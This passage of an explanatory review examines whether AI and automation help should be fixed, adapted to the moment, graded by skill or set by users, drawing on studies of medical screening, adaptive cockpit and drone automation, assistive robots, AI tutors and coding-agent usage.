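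The 2024 finding about skilled people did not clearly hold up. People gained a lot from using the AI when it was stronger than they were. When people were stronger, the combination no longer beat them by a wide margin, as it had in 2024 (0.46). Perhaps a mistake is harder to spot in a fluent explanation or a plausible block of code than in a wrong label. But the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, only 54 of the experiments had tested the AI alone, and the agents' work was checked only on small samples of papers. Still, the newer figures come from the kind of AI that experts now use, and they remove much of the support that the 2024 result gave to the case for helping experts.

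*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI divided a job between them. The 2024 paper included only three experiments that split the work in advance, but it suggested that doing this more often might help. An expert may therefore gain more by handing over whole parts of a job than by asking for a second opinion on all of it.

### When the expert is the weaker party

In mathematics and computer science, AI is now often ahead of the experts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports a case from November 2026 in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

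The case concerns minimum spanning trees. Given a set of towns and the cost of building a road between each pair, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects them all. Computer scientists had a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. They also had a non-random method that was very nearly as fast. Finding a non-random method that was just as fast had been an open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on it.

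Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with a full solution. They wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had come up with the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the result carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

These three researchers got far more help than any theory of fading would allow at their level, and it would be odd to say they should have had less. The help amplified their skill and was more useful to them than it would have been to a beginner, who could not have told whether the model's output was right. But one success does not show how often experts' checks succeed, and a paper with an undetected error would look much the same at first.

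The researchers played a slightly larger part in *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on a related problem about networks. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first version of the algorithm. The researchers then simplified it, replaced one of its components, connected another of the model's results to earlier work, and checked everything.

If the AI is better than the expert, however, it may be better to let the AI do the task than to let it advise. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which AI reading mammograms alone found about as many cancers as the standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another in which access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians diagnose cases. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

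AI being better than an expert is a good reason not to withdraw it, but the expert will not necessarily use it well. Khanna and colleagues also added something different from what the physicians were trying to add. They had a proposed proof they could test step by step, rather than having to choose between their own answer and the model's.

### Slips

Even people who know exactly how to do a task sometimes get it wrong because they are tired, rushed or interrupted. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study had clear instructions that the data did not record who had left, but afterwards three of the eight experts could not say whether it did.

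Hospitals planned for such slips long before AI. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram, however good the first one is. The best test so far of AI help for specialists took place in this programme, in a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

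For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, AI sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the readers detect cancers. Every reader in this group had that help, regardless of experience.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women both with and without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI also cut the readers' workload by 44%.

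The gain came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that came to light later, usually before the next screening, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. That second difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure this, or deaths from breast cancer.

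The result also does not measure how AI changes an individual radiologist, because the researchers randomised women, not radiologists, and measured the performance of the whole screening process. The gain could have come from the AI's sorting of the scans, its help with detection, or both. For many women the AI also replaced the second radiologist, so the remaining one had less help from colleagues. The trial does not show whether the most experienced radiologists gained more or less than the others, or how any of them would now read scans without AI.

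A Korean study, in which one radiologist read each scan, comes closer to showing how AI affects an individual reader. According to the review of mammography research, the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant rise in the number of women called back for more tests. These figures don't separate readers by skill either.

In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 40.4% of patients without AI and 54.8% with it. The AI mostly helped them find small growths, which are the easiest to overlook. But again, nobody measured whether fewer patients later got cancer.

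A machine can catch slips like these even if it is no better than the expert, as long as it makes different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Mixed groups were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because human and AI errors tended to cancel each other out. This supports giving experts help on every case, including by running a check after they have decided. It does not show that experts who see the AI's answer will use it well, since combining separate opinions is different from advising someone.

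### What checking costs

The strongest objection is that experts often have to spend time checking and redoing the AI's work. Suppose a report takes an hour to write and 20 minutes to check, and one AI draft in ten is so bad that the expert has to start again. Using AI then takes 26 minutes on average (20 for the check, plus a tenth of an hour's rewriting), which saves 34 minutes. If the check takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 56 and the expert saves only 4.

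Better AI reduces the work of checking less than one might expect. If only one draft in fifty is bad, an expert who checks them all spends nearly 17 hours finding each bad one. Most people will stop checking at some point, which is reasonable for low-stakes work, but the habit may carry over to work where the rare error matters.

Three of the eight experts in Ma and colleagues' study pasted in the task, let the agent do it and reviewed the result only superficially. One of them, a senior data scientist, handed the work to three further agents and ran out of time before reading the output. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code", the scientist told the researchers. Another of the three was the only expert in the study who distrusted AI, so distrust alone did not lead to careful checking. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their notebooks, but the notebooks were no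 better than other participants'.

*Augmentation or erosion?* adds evidence from medicine that people who do look at the AI's answer can still fail to question it. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained to use AI. These were small or single studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

One reply is to make checking easier. Another post by Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 working days. Mathematicians can instead leave the steps to the computer and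 concentrate on whether the formal statement matches what they mean.

Few jobs have a checker like Lean. No program can certify, for example, that a model of staff turnover measures what the company cares about. Asking the agent to check itself, the obvious substitute, didn't help two novices in Ma and colleagues' study catch the label leakage in their work, though one had agents criticise each other and both completed their notebooks.

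Ma and colleagues would rather have agents deliver work in smaller pieces, stop for the person's approval and point out what most needs checking. They have not yet tested whether this helps. It would at least let experts focus their attention where it is most useful, as the Swedish programme did by keeping two readers for some mammograms and giving the rest to one. That depends on whether the AI can identify the doubtful cases.

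## The case for adjusting help to the moment

In the Swedish trial, the number of readers depended on the scan, not on the radiologist's skill. Supporters of adaptive automation similarly want help to vary during a task. Their systems take over part of the work when a person is struggling or the situation is dangerous, and hand it back when the difficulty or danger passes. On this view, help should depend on whether the person can cope at that moment, which even an expert sometimes cannot do.

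The US Navy took up the idea around 1990, because fighter pilots had more information than they had time to process. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, writes that an adaptive system can take over a whole task, take over part of it, or change what it demands of the pilot, for example by accepting a spoken command instead of a manual one.

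Adjusting help to the moment depends as much on handing work back to people as on taking it from them. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, argue that having too little to do can be as disastrous as having too much, because people's attention slips and they lose track of the situation. Help can also be a burden. According to *Change detection support for supervisory controllers* (2018), software that pointed out changes to people supervising ships' positioning systems raised their workload when nothing had interrupted them.

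An invented example shows why adjusting help to the moment might be better than giving help by rank. Suppose an experienced air traffic controller can follow 12 aircraft and a trainee can follow 8, and a system takes over some of the aircraft whenever a controller has more than they can follow. With 7 aircraft, neither controller gets help. With 10, only the trainee does, and with 14 they both do. Late in a night shift, the experienced controller can follow only 9, so both get help with 10 aircraft. The trainee still gets help more often, though nobody has told the system who the trainee is, and the expert gets more help when tired. But the example assumes the system knows what each person can handle at each moment.

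### What sets off the switch

Workload depends on a person's capacity as well as the task's demands. De Greef and Arciszewski note that training raises capacity in the long run, while fatigue lowers it. A system that detects overload is therefore responding to both skill and passing conditions, and it may be unable to distinguish them. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list five kinds of trigger for adaptive automation.

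| Trigger | When help starts | What it tracks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | When something specified in advance happens, such as the start of a certain kind of attack | The situation, whoever the operator is | Designers must foresee the event, and help comes whether or not the operator needs it |
| Measured performance | When the operator's results fall below a threshold | Skill and passing state, mixed together | Real work often has no right answer to score against at the time |
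| Physiological signs | When heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | Mainly passing state | The body reacts late, and people who are working hard may still be doing well |
| Model of the operator | When software predicts overload, or infers from the operator's actions that they need help | Whatever the designers build in, which can include skill | The prediction may not fit the individual |
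| Hybrid | When a combination of these signs appears | Depends on the combination | There is more to build and tune |

A performance trigger based on an operator's last minute of results mostly measures luck, tiredness and the difficulty of that minute, while one based on several months of results mostly measures skill. Most adaptive automation uses short records, so it would be a mistake to treat its decisions as judgements about who is an expert.

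In laboratories, researchers often measure performance by giving people a second task, such as watching a gauge, and treating a drop in their score on it as a sign of overload. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unworkable in a real job, where nobody wants an artificial extra task, and say performance has to be measured on the main work. That is also difficult, because software that could tell at once that a radiologist had misread a scan would already have read it better than the radiologist.

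Their own design for warships avoids this problem by using a weaker signal. The software keeps its own assessment of every ship and aircraft nearby, whether or not the crew is assessing them too. A growing difference between the two assessments suggests that the crew may be losing track of the situation, though it doesn't show which assessment is right. The software also estimates the crew's workload from the number of ships and aircraft and how hard they are to assess.

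### One operator, several vehicles

Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger with 16 young adults, who ran simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. Each person had to identify targets that a drone had found, decide what a ground robot should do whenever it stopped, answer radio messages addressed to them, and watch a map for icons that changed position, all at the same time. The map was the hardest part. In an earlier experiment without automation, people had noticed only 9% to 44% of the changes, depending on the conditions.

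The help was software that identified the drone's targets. Each operator flew missions under three conditions. In the manual missions, the operator had no help. In the static missions, the software came on halfway through, regardless of the operator's results. In the adaptive missions, it came on at the same point, but only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

| Results after the halfway point | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
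|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Chance could explain the difference between static and adaptive missions on the questions, but it could not easily explain the differences on the map changes or the workload ratings. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that adaptive automation has an advantage over giving everyone the same help.

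The details of the experiment make that hard to accept. The 16 people flew 64 adaptive missions, and the software stayed off in only 4. In the other 60, the operator got the same help at the same moment as in a static mission. Even if the operators had noticed every change in those 4 missions, that would explain less than 4 points of the 15-point gap. So the gain cannot have come from choosing the right people to help. It may be a fluke, or the conditions may have differed in a way the researchers did not notice. The experiment does show that taking one job away from an overloaded person helps them with the others.

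Another possible explanation for results like these is that people might simply pay more attention when the level of automation changes, whatever the reason for the change. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) examined this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* by comparing two groups supervising simulated drones. The level changed with the operator's performance in one group and after set periods of time in the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, although the performance trigger caused more switches.

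A result like this doesn't prove that the trigger is useless, since a small study can miss a real difference. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with "yoked" participants, where one person's results set off the switches and a partner gets the same switches at the same times, regardless of how the partner is doing. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from the switching and not from its timing.

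### Which part of the work to hand over

Other researchers have asked which parts of a job a machine should take over when it helps. In a 2002 NASA report, *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues divided a job into four stages: taking in information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

In one experiment, 40 students, in five groups of eight, played a simplified game of air traffic control. Most of the radar screen was hidden, so the students had to find aircraft by moving a small window across it, then clear each one to land before it reached the airport or hit another. At the same time, they watched a gauge and corrected it when the pointer left the safe zone. If a student's gauge score fell well below their own average from training, the computer took over part of the radar task without warning.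 It gave that part back when the score rose well above that average.

One group never had any help. The others each had help with one stage:

- **Sensing:** the computer moved the window around the radar screen.
- **Analysis:** a table listed each aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision.
- **Decision:** a list put the aircraft in order of priority.
- **Action:** the computer issued the landing clearance itself once the student had made contact with the aircraft.

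While the help was on, students watched the gauge better if the computer was doing the sensing or the action than if it was supplying the analysis. The group with help on action also seemed to clear the most aircraft, though the difference was only marginally significant. In the second session, this group did better than the group without help even while working by hand. Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to help that comes and goes when it covers sensing and action than when it covers analysis and decisions. With only eight students per group, the evidence for this is weak, and ratings of overall workload did not differ between the groups.

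Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that the computer took over the chores of moving the window and issuing clearances, while the table of aircraft gave the students more to read. Their gauge scores got worse while the table was on the screen, but the computer would remove it only when those scores improved. A trigger based on the assumption that help reduces workload can therefore leave people stuck with help that increases it.

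Experience may make a difference. Kaber and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hilburn and others, in which experienced controllers used software that proposed flight plans and ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Their mental workload increased least when the software came on only in heavy traffic, rather than staying on or off throughout. Unlike the students, they knew the job well, which may be why they could take advice at busy moments without losing track of what they were doing.

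The NASA report also argued that software of the time could not do the higher-level thinking that air traffic control decisions require. That argument is weaker now that AI outperforms specialists at some kinds of analysis. But a busy person still has little time to read an analysis, even a better one. This suggests that an AI assistant should offer long second opinions before or after the rush and take over whole chores during it.

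### A robot that estimates the driver's skill

None of the systems discussed so far estimated the operator's skill. Milliken and Hollinger, at Oregon State University, built one that did and described it in *Modeling User Expertise for Choosing Levels of Shared Autonomy* (2017). People used a keyboard to drive a simulated robot through a field of obstacles as fast as they could, while software slowed the robot near obstacles and steered it away from them. The software could give four levels of help, called LeastHelp, SomeHelp, MoreHelp and MostHelp.

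Their method is a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when something important is hidden. Here the driver's skill is hidden, and the model allows only two possibilities, Beginner and Expert. It works as follows:

1. The software starts with equal probabilities for Beginner and Expert, and gives the driver SomeHelp.
2. The driver completes a map. The software records whether the map was easy or hard and whether the driver hit no obstacles, a few or many, which makes six possible observations.
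3. It updates the probability that the driver is an Expert, taking into account how much help the driver had on that map.
4. It chooses the level for the next map. A driver who is very probably an Expert gets LeastHelp, one who is very probably a Beginner gets MostHelp, and anyone in between gets one of the middle levels.

Two formulas set how much control the driver has at each level. The quantity *U*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the driver's influence, and it rises for as long as the driver holds down a key. There is one *U* for speed and one for steering. For a robot moving forwards:

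new speed = old speed − (1 − *U*) × (*α*₁ + *α*₂)

steering angle = *U* × driver's angle + *β* × (1 − *U*) × robot's angle

The term *α*₁ applies when there is an obstacle on any side, and *α*₂ only when there is one in front. At MostHelp, *α*₁ is 2, *α*₂ is 0.8 and *β* is 2. The robot loses 2.8 units of speed at each update if it approaches an obstacle head-on while the driver isn't pressing a key. When *U* is one half, the robot's steering counts twice as much as the driver's. At LeastHelp, *α*₁ and *β* are 0 and *α*₂ is 0.25, so the robot never steers and hardly slows down. At every level, a driver who holds a key long enough pushes *U* to 1 and overrules the robot.

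Milliken and Hollinger tested the system on 14 people, who first drove 30 practice maps while the software estimated their skill. Drivers it rated as probable beginners hit more obstacles, as expected, since the estimate was based on obstacles hit. They also took longer to finish, which is better evidence that the estimate reflected skill. One driver looked like a beginner for the first 15 maps and then like an expert, and the software's estimate changed to match.

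Everyone then drove five more maps twice, once with LeastHelp and once with MostHelp. On average they hit 3.1 obstacles with LeastHelp and 1.6 with MostHelp. But they pressed keys for longer with MostHelp, 72 seconds against 56, partly because some were steering against the robot. The researchers used the estimates from the end of practice to class 10 of the 14 as experts and 4 as beginners.

| Effect of MostHelp compared with LeastHelp, over five maps | Beginners | Experts |
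|---|---|---|
| Fewer obstacles hit | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Extra time to finish | 7.5 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Extra time pressing keys | 16.6 seconds | 16.2 seconds |

The help slowed both groups by about the same amount, but it prevented five times as many collisions for beginners. Milliken and Hollinger conclude that experts should have the controller that lets them go faster. Whether they are right depends on how bad a collision is. On these figures, MostHelp added about 2 seconds for each collision it prevented for beginners and about 11 for experts. If avoiding a collision is worth 5 seconds, beginners should have the help and experts should not, but if a collision damages an expensive robot or hurts somebody, everyone should have it. The reduction in experts' collisions is also so small and variable that the true figure could be zero.

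The study did not compare the system with giving everyone the same level of help. During practice the software assigned help by skill, but there was no comparison group, and during the test every driver got both extremes of help. So the experiment suggests that beginners gain more from this kind of help, but it does not show that a robot that estimates skill would do better than one with a single well-chosen setting.

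The "experts" were also people who had just learned a driving game in a session of about half an hour. Milliken and Hollinger hope the model could detect an expert tiring as well as a beginner improving. That would be useful, but it would also mean that the model's "Expert" label describes how well someone is driving at the moment, so a tired professional and a fresh novice could get the same label. That may not matter when choosing how much help to give on the next map, but the label would be a poor basis for deciding whom to train.

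### Adaptive training

Training programmes use similar methods, but to improve how the person performs later. *Advancing Expertise Development Through Adaptive Human-AI Training* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 12 studies of programmes that adjusted difficulty, feedback or support to the learner, in fields such as aviation, medicine and defence. The average effect was 0.72 for novices, 0.45 for intermediate learners and 0.32 for advanced learners.

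Johnson connects the findings to the expertise reversal effect, but on average advanced learners still gained from adaptive training, though less than novices did. The figures also measure how much people gain from adaptive training, not from help itself. For example, a programme that improved advanced learners' results by cutting back their support would count towards the 0.32. So the decline from 0.72 to 0.32 is not a reason to give advanced learners either more or less support.

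Johnson's explanation is that the programmes' assessments are based on learners' accuracy and speed, which are good signs of early progress but much weaker signs of the skills experts develop later, such as recognising a situation at a glance or changing strategy under pressure. If so, better measures would bring bigger gains for advanced learners. Another possible explanation is that these learners had less room to improve.

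The effect plausibly declines with expertise, but twelve studies are too few to show by how much. Johnson's search began with 1,245 records, and many of the studies that remained had fewer than 30 people in each condition. With 30 people in each of two groups, an effect size has a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, which is more than the difference in effect between novices and advanced learners. Johnson adds that the studies measured different things, that few followed learners beyond the first sessions, and that researchers are more likely to publish successes.

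### When the switching does harm

A system that changes how much it helps can surprise its user. In pilot trials, Milliken and Hollinger did not tell drivers which level of help was on. Drivers often failed to realise that the controller had changed, drove as they had on the last map, made mistakes and became frustrated. In the main study, the researchers showed the current controller's name at the top of the screen.

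Surprise is more serious when people lose track of who is in charge. If an operator thinks the machine is handling an alarm but it has just handed that job back, nobody is handling it. In *Teaming With Technology*, a separate review of adaptive automation at work, Johnson (2025) also notes that operators who don't expect a change may fail to take over when needed. Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which automation that responded to poor performance sometimes made people more tired and anxious than automation that responded to events. Some may have worried that the machine would take over whenever they made a mistake.

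Expert users may dislike performance-triggered help more than other users do, because a small mistake they are already correcting produces much the same signal as the start of a failure.

Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, found harm in an experiment on remote driving. Sixty students drove a simulated ground robot along a route, watched its video for armed people, and reported changes on a map. About half had automation that drove the robot, and the rest had a sound that played whenever the map changed. Each student worked both with the help always on and with help that turned on and off depending on the difficulty of the map task.

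Among the students with automated driving, adaptive help lowered the share of map changes they identified from 43.3% to 40.8%. It also raised their workload, judging by the variation in their heart rate. Taylor calls adaptive driving automation "clearly detrimental".

The overall results are more mixed. Across both groups, students spotted 75.3% of the armed people with adaptive help and 71.3% with constant help. In the group with the sound, adaptive help reduced workload but cut the share of map changes identified from 59.7% to 50.3%. The drop is to be expected, since the sound that alerted them was off half the time.

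The map task became harder or easier every six minutes, and the help followed three minutes later, a delay meant to represent the time a real system would need to notice the change. As a result, the help was on for exactly half of the busy time and half of the quiet time, so it was no more likely to be there when students needed it than when they didn't. The experiment is therefore a fair test of a slow trigger but gives little evidence about a fast one. However, designers do not yet have triggers that are both fast and accurate, and switching at every brief sign of trouble would cause more of the surprises that people dislike.

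Taylor's explanation is that the driving help was the wrong kind of help. The students were short of visual attention because they had two things to watch, and driving was the easy part. Having the system take over the driving and then hand it back distracted them without reducing the overload. This agrees with the NASA study on one point, that a system that steps in needs to know what the person is short of as well as that they need help.

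Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* recommends that the screen always show which mode is on and why the system chose it, for instance that it is assisting because workload is high. It also suggests combining triggers, so that the system switches modes after a bad result only if there are also signs of overload, or having the system ask before it steps in. Above all, people should be able to overrule the switch quickly, which gives them some of the authority that adaptable automation gives them from the start.

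Johnson pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation moderately improved performance (an effect size of 0.35) and reduced workload (0.50). The gains were largest when the operator's state triggered the adaptation, and smallest and least consistent when the operator's performance did. Adaptive automation was sometimes compared with fixed automation and sometimes with no automation, so part of the gain may be what any help would have given. The review lists only 22 references, some of them books and earlier reviews, so a reader cannot check which 35 studies it included. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long run.

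De Greef and Arciszewski reduce the surprise in another way. Their software assesses every ship and aircraft all the time, so a switch changes only how its assessments are used. At the lowest level, the crew can look them up. At the next, the software alerts the crew when its assessment differs from theirs. Above that, it acts but notifies the crew, who can stop it, and at the highest level it acts alone. The crew can also hand over some aircraft and keep others, so a change need not affect the whole job.

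They also accept that some help should not depend on how the crew is doing. People who are not overloaded still get distracted, fixate on one thing or put off a hard decision. If an aircraft comes within a set distance of the ship and nobody has identified it, the system steps in even if the crew isn't busy.

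## The case for letting the user set the level of help

Ordinary cruise control is an example of adaptable automation. The driver chooses when to turn it on, what speed to set and when to turn it off, and the system does not change the setting on its own.

The main argument for leaving the choice to users is that they know things the software cannot detect. Suppose an office manager asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula at five in the afternoon, with payroll due, and asks the same question the next morning to learn how the formula works. The manager's skill has not changed, but only the manager knows that the first request calls for a finished answer and the second for an explanation. People also differ in ways a general rule can miss. According to *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018), these differences are one reason more automation does not always reduce workload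 or improve performance.

A manager answers for the payroll, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for work while software decides how much help they get with it. User control also removes most of the surprise that adaptive systems cause, because people know when they have changed a setting. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of factory systems that model the worker as well as the machine, recommends that workers know when assistance is active, what the robot is controlling and how to take back control. A person who turned the assistance on should know all of this, though they may forget.

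### Being graded by software

A system that adjusts its help to skill has to judge how skilled each user is, and people can object to that judgement as well as to the help. A solicitor returning from a year's leave might type hesitantly for a week, leading the assistant to class them as a beginner, add long explanations and stop letting them send documents without review. The solicitor might find those settings useful if they had chosen them, but when software imposes them, they amount to a demotion with nobody to appeal to. The demotion would matter more if the firm's managers could see the rating.

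The objection is weak when an assistant only shortens its explanations, since the user can ask for more. It is much stronger when the system takes away something people need for their work, such as full answers or direct control, based on a few minutes of clumsy use.

One of the experiments behind Johnson's warning about tired and anxious operators gives some support for letting users set the level. In it, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated, highly automated process plant and were then tested for four hours, partly in loud noise. One group set the level of automation themselves, a second had it change after certain events, and a third had it change with their performance. No group clearly performed best. But people who set their own level managed the plant more actively and felt more confident than either of the other groups, and they reported less workload, fatigue and anxiety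 than the group whose level depended on performance.

### Choosing as an extra job

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues found the opposite for workload in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Students used a joystick to keep a circle on cross hairs while also switching pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at the right level and watching gauges for faults that an automatic system had missed. The computer could take over the joystick task.

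In the first experiment, scalp electrodes measured each student's brain activity, and the computer switched the joystick task between manual and automatic to keep the student's engagement steady. In the second, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. Each of these students had a yoked partner who got the same switches at the same times, a kind of comparison Ruff and colleagues later recommended.

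| Average result | Brain signals set the help | Their partners | Student set the help | Their partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Gauge faults caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

Timing the help by brain signals made no significant difference to any of these results. Students who set their own help did significantly worse on the fuel job than their partners and reported a higher workload. If people had a useful sense of when they needed help, they should have beaten partners who got it at times someone else chose. The only significant difference between the two experiments was in workload, which was higher for students who set their own help than for those whose brain signals set it.

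Bailey and colleagues conclude that deciding when to ask for help is itself a task. This fits their data, in which most students used the automation only about 7% of the time, or about six presses per 15-minute trial. Pressing the bar so rarely is unlikely to have tired them, but monitoring their own performance to decide when to press it might have. Students who pressed more often did worse with the joystick, though this may only be because struggling students asked for more help.

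The button's design probably made things worse. Drivers would soon stop using cruise control that switched itself off every ten seconds, and Bailey and colleagues concede that longer spells might have worked better. Their result is a good reason not to make busy people choose repeatedly, but a weaker reason to reject a setting that lasts all afternoon.

### What people do with the choice

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, studied 885 students in a university programming course. The students did three short tasks with an AI tutor that had guardrails to stop it from writing code. A "See Solution" button switched the guardrails off, and the teachers had told students they were welcome to use it. Half of the students (440) pressed it for at least one task, and 14% pressed it for all three.

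Students who used the button to get a finished answer for every task averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, against 73 for those who never used it. Those who used it once or twice did as well as those who never used it. The weakest quarter of the class were twice as likely as the strongest quarter to use it every time. So weaker students took more help, as the theory of fading says they should, but they got finished answers instead of guidance. The study cannot show whether the answers held them back.

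Many students used the button because they were stuck or short of time, while others wanted to check finished work or were curious about another solution. Some blamed themselves, and one asked the teachers not to "give us the option to be lazy". Of those who didn't use it, some said the solution would spoil the learning, and some thought using it was cheating, although the teachers allowed it.

The figure of one half may overstate how much students dislike guardrails. The first task told them to ask the tutor to write the code, which it was bound to refuse. The restricted tutor also could not see the task description, whereas the button sent it to the model. Still, more context does not necessarily make a restricted tutor popular. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), a randomised trial with 132 students, reports that of four tutors, students gave the lowest ratings to one that taught by asking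 questions and had full context.

Students might not stay within an AI tutor's restrictions even if they couldn't turn them off. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which students used unrestricted AI tools against course rules, and one in which pupils whose tutor only asked questions at first did the minimum and later refused to do even that. If a tutor lets students turn off its restrictions, teachers can at least see who does so and when.

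At work, people tend to give an AI agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask for approval before each action or run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

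Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although people who found the agent disappointing may have left long before their 750th session. Some users also interrupted to set the level of help. In 7% of interruptions, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally.

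The number of sessions a user has had measures skill with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines domain skill in about 400,000 sessions. A Claude model read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. The agent took about 5 actions per instruction from novices and about 12 per instruction from experts. Overall, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

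Much of the gap between experts and novices seems to come from differences in the work they bring. Among sessions with similar kinds of work, task value, occupation and model, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with only 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top. The rating also depended partly on how precisely people gave instructions, which might lead to longer runs regardless of expertise. But none of this suggests that skilled people ask for less help when they can choose. They hand over more of the execution, which this report counts as control rather than guidance.

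### Control at the cost of results

Some people want control even when it makes the result worse. In a study of robots that combine the user's commands with their own, people performed better when the robot did more, but had less "sense of agency", the feeling of being in control (*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, 2025). Gopinath and colleagues studied 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, and found that some preferred keeping control to getting the best performance (cited in Zhou, Yang and colleagues, *SAPS*, 2026).

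Preferring to keep control can be reasonable, because people want more than to finish the task. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* mentions an expert user of a robotic arm who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. Even so, people value the independence that such arms give them. *Exploring a GPT-based large language model for variable autonomy* cites a study in which people who controlled a robot by hand had fewer stress symptoms and a lower heart rate than people with an autonomous one. It also cites a finding that fully autonomous robots may discourage people with motor impairments from using the abilities they still have, which is similar to the worry about deskilling.

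People can feel in control of a machine without operating it by hand. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people rated household robots with four levels of autonomy. A robot that the user had programmed largely preserved the user's feeling of control, even though it then acted alone. People wanted more direct control when the stakes were high, such as when the robot was making a snack for a child with allergies.

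The help users prefer also depends on how hard the task is. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared a robot arm that helped from the start with one that waited until it was confident of the user's goal. Users had no clear preference when picking up objects, but they preferred the early help for the harder task of feeding.

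Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that people seldom want control so much that they refuse all help. Thirteen people used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The robot alone succeeded 8% of the time and people alone 35%, but three ways of combining them succeeded 64% to 77% of the time. Nobody ranked working alone first. The most popular method, with six first-place votes, was also the most successful. With this method, the robot worked by itself until the person touched the controls, and then the person had full control.

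In the simulated tasks, a less flexible method gave the robot half the control whenever the person was steering, and it was no more successful than the person working alone. Zhou and colleagues think the likely cause was a task in which the person had to keep moving in the opposite direction to the robot. Both methods gave much the same help, but they differed in whether the person could overrule it.

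### The software proposes, the user decides

The main objection to user control is that people misjudge when they need help. Someone absorbed in an emergency may not notice that they are overloaded, and a student facing a deadline may want an answer that does them no good. People's confidence is a poor guide, as it was in Ma and colleagues' study.

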